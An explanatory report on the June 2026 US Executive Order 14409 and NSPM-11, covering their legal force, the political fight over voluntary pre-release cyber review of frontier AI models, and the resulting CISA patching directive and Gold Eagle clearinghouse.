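# Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11: how the US government deals with frontier AI developers

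## What did Trump sign in June 2026?

US President Donald Trump signed two directives on artificial intelligence in the first week of June 2026: Executive Order 14409 and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Both concern how the federal government deals with the few companies that build the most capable AI models.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order instructs agencies to harden government networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattack, and to design a voluntary procedure for developers to let the government examine their most cyber-capable models before release. On June 5, he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum in which he directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and he sets terms for the companies that supply it.

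The memorandum is dated June 5, both in its own text and in its entry in the official compilation of presidential documents, the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, gives the date as June 6. Some of the confusion may come from how close together the events were, since the order also appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, on June 5.

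### What an order and a memorandum can do

An executive order is a written directive from the President, normally to executive branch officials. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021), but Presidents have issued such orders since George Washington. An order has legal force only where the President draws on a power that the Constitution grants or Congress has delegated. Both June texts open with a general appeal to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", but neither refers to any statute that gives the President power over AI developers.

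A national security presidential memorandum is the same kind of thing under another name. Presidents have relied on national security directives since the Second World War, and each administration renames them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump issues National Security Presidential Memoranda. Joe Biden issued National Security Memoranda. NSPM-11 replaces one of these, NSM-25, which dealt with AI.

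The practical difference is that an executive order must appear in the Federal Register in almost all cases, while a security directive need not. A President can therefore keep a directive secret from the start, as Harold Relyea, a long-serving specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told the Federation of American Scientists for *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013). Many directives stay secret for decades. The White House chose to publish NSPM-11, but the memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so the public text is not the full instruction.

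The memorandum is legally no weaker than the executive order. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, the governing legal opinion from 2000, says that a directive's legal effect depends on the substance of the President's action, not the form of the document. Both kinds of document also stay in force under a new President until that President changes or revokes them. NSM-25, for example, remained in force for more than sixteen months after Biden left office, until Trump ended it with one line of NSPM-11.

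Both instruments directly bind only agencies, not companies. Richards quotes a 1957 congressional study which found that executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". That indirect effect can still be large. In 2014, for example, Obama set a minimum wage for federal contractors by ordering agencies to require it in their contracts. NSPM-11 affects AI suppliers in much the same way. Order 14409 uses a softer mechanism, because developers can choose whether to take part in its review procedure.

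The two texts end with nearly identical standard clauses. NSPM-11 seems to copy its version from an executive order, since the closing section of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) twice has "This order" where one would expect "This memorandum". Though standard, the clauses determine much of what either document can achieve.

Under the first clause, nothing in the directive impairs "the authority granted by law" to a department or its head. Agencies therefore kept any compulsory powers they already had over AI companies, such as powers over exports.

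The second clause makes everything subject to existing law and "the availability of appropriations". Only Congress can appropriate money, and neither text provides any. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The order puts the Treasury in charge of forming it, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

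Under the third clause, the directive creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If an agency kept a developer's unreleased model for longer than the order allows, the developer could complain to the White House but could not ask a judge to enforce the order. Any legal remedy would have to come from a statute, the Constitution or an agreement between the developer and the agency.

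Courts have upheld this limit. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal managers to bargain with unions over a wider range of issues, and some agencies refused. Government Executive's *Court rules managers can't be legally forced to bargain* (1999) reports that a federal appeals court held that the unions had no legal recourse. The judges wrote that only the White House could enforce the order, "through persuasion and, ultimately, termination of the resisting official". *B-208593.7* (1989), a decision by the GAO, Congress's audit office, had also treated White House review of regulations as generally beyond the courts, because the order behind it dealt with internal management and gave outsiders no rights.

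The one remaining route is to challenge what an agency does to carry out the President's directive. A court cannot review the directive itself under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies act, but it can review the agency's action and, Richards notes, may set it aside if it conflicts with a statute. So a company that lost business because of NSPM-11 might well get a hearing. It would have to argue that the agency broke the law, because arguing that the agency misread the memorandum would not help.

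The directives carry more weight inside the government than these limits suggest. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, presidential instructions often do not formally bind anyone, but officials whom the President can fire seldom disregard them.

### The companies, and the government's two roles

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise documents, answer questions and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

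Both June texts use the phrase "frontier models", but neither defines it. The order adds a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". A model is covered if the Director of the National Security Agency finds that its cyber capability is above a classified threshold.

The government meets these developers in two roles. It examines their products, and it buys them.

The government was already examining AI models well before June. The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models for security testing by the time of the order. The government was already buying AI systems too. In May 2026 the Department of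 War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls this achievement historic.

Both roles stem from what the models can do. Klare recounts that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, proved highly proficient at finding flaws in existing computer code. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair weak points, but attackers can use it to find the same weak points and break in. A government that runs many computer systems has reason to learn what the model can do before outsiders get it, and equally good reason to want it for its own staff.

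These interests can conflict. An examiner may want more time with a model, while NSPM-11's policy is to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". The government also has less leverage as an examiner than as a buyer. A developer can decline a voluntary examination, and nothing in the order lets an agency insist. As a buyer, the government can set conditions without a special statute and buy elsewhere if a developer refuses them.

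The National Security Agency has two roles. It decides which models the order covers, and it also belongs to the group Trump has told to adopt these models faster. NSPM-11 calls this group the national security enterprise, which includes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role.

### The offices involved

Eight offices recur in the story of the two instruments. Some have a part in both, and others in only one.

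| Office | What it does | In Order 14409 | In NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), within the Department of War | Gathers signals intelligence, such as intercepted foreign communications, and works on cybersecurity | Leading part | Leading part |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), within Homeland Security | Protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | Leading part | Not named |
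| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST at the Commerce Department | Tests AI models | Not named, though NIST's Director has a consulting part | Not named |
| National Cyber Director | Advises the President on cybersecurity and coordinates policy on it | Consulting part | Reviews strategy and testing methods |
| Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the President's science adviser | Advises on science and technology policy, including AI | Consulting part | Coordinates and reviews |
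| Treasury Department | Manages federal finances and works with banks on their security | Leading part | Supporting part |
| Department of War | Runs the armed forces | Leading part, mostly through the NSA | Leading part |
| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies | Not named | Leading part |

"Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Trump introduced it as a secondary title by executive order in September 2025, and both June texts use it. The initials "DoD" still appear in places, such as in the number of the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons that must be revised under NSPM-11.

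The most striking gap in the table is that neither document names CAISI, the one federal body whose job is testing AI models. The memorandum is also not addressed to the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI. Commerce has some input in the order through NIST, but the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead.

A national security system is, roughly, a government computer or communications system that does secret or military work. The legal definition, in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, covers systems that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for code-making and code-breaking related to national security, for commanding military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to directly carrying out military or intelligence missions, except routine ones such as payroll or personnel records, and any system that must be protected at all times because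 it holds classified information.

The line between national security systems and other federal systems matters because different people defend each kind. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets the rules for national security systems, and the Director of the NSA acts as their "National Manager". CISA largely looks after ordinary civilian systems, such as those at the Department of Agriculture. Trump's order gives separate instructions for each kind and refers to the statute for the definition (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). NSPM-11 is mostly about national security systems, and it defines the enterprise it covers to include the agencies that develop, deploy or use them.

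Despite this overlap in people and subject matter, neither text mentions the other. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum lists the June order, but only as one of a series of Trump's actions on AI since July 2025. Outside readers have linked the two. Klare treats them as a single turn toward caution, and the Congressional Research Service calls NSPM-11 "a related document" and describes part of it as supporting the order's objectives. That last description is the Service's own reading, since the memorandum contains no such wording.

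## Why did an administration opposed to AI regulation create a review of new models?

The administration changed its position because new AI models became very good at finding and exploiting software flaws in the spring of 2026. Officials first dealt with this case by case. Some then pressed for a standing procedure, and Trump accepted one after they shortened it.

### The policy before 2026

Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. In a second order that week, he told agencies to find and undo any actions they had taken under Biden's order that held back AI development. The law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes Trump's order of December 11, 2025, as part of a White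 House effort to replace a patchwork of state AI laws with a national standard.

The government kept its arrangements for testing models throughout. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

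By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure everything the model can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

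The May agreements were less of a break with earlier policy than Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) suggested when it called them a sharp change from rapid innovation without guardrails. The arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were by then almost two years old. The administration was also reluctant to publicize the new agreements, or at least did so poorly. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement from its website by May 11. The link later led to CAISI's own site.

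### What Mythos and GPT-5.5 could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

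By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

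Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. The number was low partly because the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. But several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The practical case for giving defenders a head start is that a model can now find flaws faster than people can fix them.

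The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. The hardest exercise in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

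OpenAI was close behind. It had released GPT-5.5 in April, and on May 7 it began offering a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the variant mainly to refuse fewer security tasks, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It reported that early users had used the variant to confirm serious flaws but, unlike Anthropic, did not say how many.

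The better evidence comes from the ordinary GPT-5.5, which completed the same 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts in later tests by AISI. A newer version of Mythos completed it in 6. A second company had matched the original Mythos result on this test within weeks, so an arrangement between the US government and Anthropic alone would soon have missed much of the problem.

### Case-by-case control

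The first officials to respond were those responsible for banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). At the time, Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

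Although it opposed licensing, the White House then blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, according to press reports cited by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. He adds that the government scrutinised OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 less closely, although that model was almost as capable.

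Officials disagreed about how far to go and who should be in charge. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Commerce wanted to keep its lead on testing through CAISI, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn summarises. One argument for giving it to the intelligence agencies was that CAISI's staff may lack the classified information or advanced cyber expertise the work requires.

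Bessent's prominence probably also explains why the order, oddly, gives the Treasury a leading part in a programme to find and repair software flaws. An unnamed industry source complained to Axios that the Treasury's expertise in this area was unclear.

### The signing that Trump called off

By the third week of May the agencies had a draft. Someone with knowledge of the negotiations leaked it, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Most of it dealt with the government's own cyber defences. The disputed part was a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under the draft, the framework could not be read as a licensing requirement.

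On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump publicly explained that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

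It is less certain who persuaded Trump, because nearly all the published accounts come from anonymous sources. They agree that David Sacks played a central part. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down in March as Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency but still advised him. According to sources in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's sources also credited the three men, and said they had found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk denied responsibility. Officials had believed that Sacks supported the order, so his late objections surprised them, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

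Sacks reportedly objected that companies already cooperated with the government, that a review would slow releases and help China, and that a voluntary system would work as a licence in practice. He also feared that a later administration could make it compulsory. Gizmodo cites a different explanation from Politico, that the top chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. One of Axios' sources thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

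The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary review. Their models had prompted the order and would have been among the first to face a delay.

### How the order came back

The order came back twelve days later. Two unnamed officials told WIRED that Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived it (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*). Executives at several of the largest AI firms also told the administration that it could not put off a decision forever, because their models would only get more powerful. Aides worked through the weekend, and Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on Monday, June 1. Trump approved the order that night and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

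According to a source quoted in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks won concessions including a shorter window, a voluntary framework where others wanted a mandatory one, and coverage limited to advanced models. The source said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for the language against licensing. Comparing the leaked draft with the signed text in the Federal Register suggests that Sacks won less than the source claimed, at least after May 21.

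| Feature | Leaked May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | The same |
| Clause against mandatory licensing | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's consulting part | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the Director of NIST |

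Only the last two rows changed. Sacks may well have won the other points earlier in May, since he attended briefings on the order before the planned signing, but points that appear in both texts cannot explain why Trump rejected one and signed the other. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies the same two differences and adds that some in the industry had wanted a 14-day window. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

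Sacks praised the signed order. He stressed that it expressly forbids a licensing regime and so could not become an "FDA for AI", as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported. The White House also said that it was not overseeing all new models, because such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

### The case against a review, and the case for it

Opponents' first concern was that, in a close race with China, every week a finished model waits is a week of lost advantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who supported the May draft, accepted that this was a real drawback, since a company that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. They also doubted whether CAISI could keep up, and cited a remark by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all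 six had qualified for a 90-day review, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day review. The shorter window therefore addressed much of this objection.

The cut from 90 days to 30 also hurt defenders less than it might seem. The government's window closes when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, who can then start repairing their own software. Neither text limits how long they may have before the public release.

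The fear that a voluntary review would become compulsory is harder to answer. The clause against licensing controls how officials may read the order, but a later President could replace the order. That President would still need legal authority to compel developers, which the order does not supply, but could build on the testing process it creates. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the order, without alarm, as a "proof-of-concept for a more robust oversight model".

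Other critics worried more about officials' discretion than about delay. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order "a step in the right direction", O'Brien reports, but objected to how much it lets the Director of the NSA decide. He warned that the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had applied it fairly.

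Supporters replied that officials already had this discretion, with fewer rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without an order, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". The different treatment of Mythos and GPT-5.5 supports their point. But officials can still pressure companies informally under a voluntary framework, so it could just as easily add to the back channels as replace them.

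Trump's populist supporters wanted much more. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and more than 60 others signed a letter that week urging the president to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The group behind the letter was Humans First, whose slogan is that technology should serve humans, "not replace them". A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The exact percentages deserve some caution given the institute's position, but other polls also found that most Republicans fear AI's effect on jobs.

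Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". That is only partly fair, because Biden required reporting from developers of models above a certain size, whereas Trump's review is optional and covers only cyber capability.

Frazier and Rozenshtein addressed their last argument to the strongest opponents of regulation. They wrote that if a public model enabled a major cyberattack and the government had no procedure in place, a White House under pressure would improvise one and probably overreach. Cooper and colleagues also expected a serious AI-enabled breach to reopen the debate over mandatory review.

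## What does Executive Order 14409 ask of developers and agencies?

Order 14409 invites AI developers to do three things before they release a model with strong cyber capabilities, but it requires nothing of them. It also gives federal agencies nine tasks, most of which concern securing computer systems rather than examining AI models. The order takes up three pages of the Federal Register.

Trump gave the agencies 30 days for most of the cyber defence work and 60 days for the rest. The Congressional Research Service calculated that these periods ended on July 2 and August 1, 2026.

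| Part of the order | Task | Who is in charge | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Give priority to defending national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| 2(b) | Do the same for the military's own systems | Secretary of War | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Issue directives and guidance to protect civilian federal networks and help others get security tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
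| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | July 2 |
| 2(e) | Check whether existing grants could fund AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| 2(f) | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| 3(a) | Build a classified benchmark and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
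| 3(b) | Design the voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Attorney General | No date |

### Which models count as covered

Section 3 first requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which evaluators can score different models, and this one might include a simulated attack on a company network, like the one AISI used on Mythos. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model.

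The benchmark is classified. The order gives no reason, but two are easy to guess. A published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry the NSA most, and a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents developers from working out from public information whether their models are covered.

Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but only "as appropriate". *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet on the order, describes a more generous process "against which industry may assess their models". Companies could do that only if the agencies gave them at least some of the tests, which the order does not guarantee.

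Trump's order sorts models by what they can do, whereas Biden's sorted them by size. Sorting by capability is a better way to identify dangerous models, because a small model that is good at hacking may be more dangerous than a large one that is not. But it gives less warning, since a developer knows roughly how large a model will be before training it and has to test the model to find out what it can do.

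The order also does not specify whether the threshold should move as models improve. If it stays fixed, ordinary new models will cross it and the NSA will have far more to examine. The speed with which GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos suggests this could happen soon. If the threshold rises with the frontier, models that would have alarmed officials in April 2026 will later go unexamined.

The Director of the NSA makes the decision. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War, but does not need their agreement. The order does not require the Director to consult the Treasury, which is listed first among the agencies that build the process, or Commerce, which houses the government's AI testers. Commerce can advise on the design of the process but has no stated part in the decision.

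The order does not make entirely clear whether the Director decides only the threshold or also which models meet it. It gives the Director "such a determination" right after a sentence about setting the threshold, so the phrase might refer only to the threshold. A later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government", not the Director, whether a particular model is covered. The ambiguity may not matter much in practice, since whoever sets the threshold largely decides which models meet it.

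### What developers may do

A developer may ask the government whether a model is covered, even while the model is still "under development". The order sets no deadline for the answer, and the answer doesn't commit the developer to anything. Under the order, a company that learns from the NSA that its model is covered can still release it the next day.

A developer may also give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days", in the period "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that receive a covered model early, chiefly so that they can use it to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. The public release comes later, and the order does not set the interval between the two releases. People often misread this part as giving the government the model 30 days before the public.

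For example, if a developer planned to give a model to its partners on September 1, the government could have it from August 2. Releasing the model to the public on September 2, in December or never would be consistent with the order.

The Congressional Research Service describes the 30-day window correctly in its summary of the order, but later writes that agencies would have time to probe models "before public release". That is true, since partners get the models before the public does, but a reader who saw only the later passage would probably think the 30 days come right before public release.

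The order caps the government's examination at 30 days and sets no minimum, so a developer that takes part could offer a week. If it offered the full 30 days and then spent more time on its partners' repairs, the public might wait well over a month.

Section 3 does not require a developer to wait for a result before releasing a model. If the NSA still has questions on the thirtieth day, it can ask the developer to hold the model back, but the developer may go ahead. The 30 days are counted back from the partner stage, so the clause gives no date to count from if a company releases a model directly to the public.

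Finally, the order invites developers to work with the government to choose the trusted partners. Anthropic at first picked its own partners for Mythos, but the order makes this a joint decision. Early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. It does not specify how many there may be, whether foreign companies qualify, or who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

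The choice of who gets early access matters commercially as well as for security. A bank that gets a covered model two months before its rivals can repair its software first, and a security firm can start building products around the model. Developers choosing alone may favour large organisations, such as several of Anthropic's launch partners.

Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A rural hospital with no security staff would probably find patches made by others more useful than a model.

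### What the licensing clause rules out

Under Section 3(c), nothing in "this section shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Sacks relied on this clause when he said the order could not become an "FDA for AI".

This is a rule about how to read section 3. If the NSA cited section 3 as authority for requiring a developer to get approval before releasing a model, the developer could reply that the section excludes that reading. The agencies also could not use section 3 to add a compulsory permit to the voluntary framework.

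But the clause concerns only what section 3 authorises, so it does not stop agencies from requiring licences under their statutory powers, such as the Commerce Department's export controls. It also names only licensing, preclearance and permits, so it would not rule out a duty to report test results. Section 3 would not authorise such a duty, however, because the framework it describes is voluntary.

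The clause also refers to "new" models, so it is doubtful that it applies to restrictions on a model already in use. This gap matters in practice because in June the administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

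The White House left out the words "in this section" when it summarised the clause. According to its fact sheet, the order "expressly states that nothing shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, which sounds like a ban that covers the whole government. Sacks described the order in much the same way. Trump could have told every agency not to use its existing powers to require licences for AI models, but he did not.

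### Promised protections and missing rules

A developer that hands over an unreleased model takes a risk, since a thief who copied it could use it or sell it. The order therefore makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements of several kinds:

- confidentiality and nondisclosure, which limit whom officials may tell;
- cybersecurity, to keep outsiders from stealing the model;
- insider risk, meaning theft or leaks by the government's own staff;
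- intellectual property;
- the use that officials may make of the model.

The limits on use may prove to be the most important of these. A model that is good at finding software flaws would be valuable for the NSA's intelligence work, and the order does not say whether the agency may target foreign computer systems with a model it received for examination. The order also does not define "access". A developer could let officials use the model remotely on the developer's servers or give them a copy, which would carry a much greater risk of theft.

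The Congressional Research Service raises two further concerns for companies. Participating developers may face probing questions about how they built a model, what data they trained it on and how it behaved when they tried to make it misbehave. Holding sensitive details about many models in federal systems would also make those systems a more attractive target.

The order also has no rule for what happens if the NSA finds a model dangerous. If the NSA concluded that a model could help an attacker shut down a power grid, section 3 would not let it block the release or require changes, nor would it have to tell the developer everything it found. A developer has no right of appeal if it thinks the NSA has wrongly classed its model as covered. The finding has no binding consequence, so a developer has little formal need to appeal, but a company that hopes to sell to the government may find the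 NSA's opinion hard to ignore.

A voluntary review can also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to reveal the risks. It adds that the order does not make clear what resources the benchmark needs or which organisations should do the technical work. Agencies had to settle such questions in the framework they finished around August 1, which they have not published.

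### Federal networks and small operators

The cyber-defence half of the order has a firmer legal basis, because in most of it Trump is telling agencies how to protect the government's own systems. CISA could already do this through Binding Operational Directives, which are security instructions that civilian federal agencies must follow.

CISA (2026) issued directive 26-04 on June 10, eight days after Trump signed the order. The directive requires agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, four criteria determine how urgent a flaw is:

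- the affected system is publicly exposed;
- an attacker could fully automate the attack;
- the attack would give control of the system;
- there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the new time limits. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules.

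A three-day deadline is a large change from current practice. CISA officials cited figures from Verizon showing that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair was 43 days. But CISA says few flaws are that urgent. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

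The order was probably only part of the reason for the directive. CISA said the directive reflected the order's priorities, but its own notice does not mention the order. It had also discussed the shorter deadlines with several agencies beforehand. CISA had most likely done much of the work before Trump signed the order, since eight days is very little time to write rules that rework two earlier directives.

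The directive does not bind anyone outside the federal government. CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local authorities and infrastructure operators to follow it, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications. The order also tells CISA to help operators such as community banks and small water utilities get tools and services. But the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would fund the expanded services for states and local authorities.

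A President cannot create a crime, so in section 4 Trump tells the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws, including those on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The priority applies to anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or to commit another crime while doing so. It expressly includes people who use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to take data for a criminal purpose.

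### The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

The most visible result of the cyber-defence half is the Treasury's clearinghouse, a central point for collecting reports of software flaws and passing them to people who can fix them. The order tells it to coordinate who scans which software, to find and confirm flaws, and to help decide which repairs come first and distribute the patches.

The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026), twelve days after the deadline. Officials described it as already operating, so the Treasury may still have formed it on time.

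There is a good case for such a body. Cybersecurity Dive reports that open-source developers say they are overwhelmed by AI-generated reports of flaws, some of them startlingly accurate. If ten teams run similar models on the same popular program, its maintainer may receive ten reports of the same flaw. Removing the duplicates would save maintainers' time, which was already the bottleneck in Anthropic's project.

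CISA released a working tool on August 14, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The tool takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, an existing platform for coordinated disclosure that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately so that a fix can be ready before the flaw becomes public. CISA advises people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

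In July, The Record reported, a senior White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government were working to "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws. The tool CISA released in August is more modest and mainly sorts incoming reports. Gold Eagle also coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

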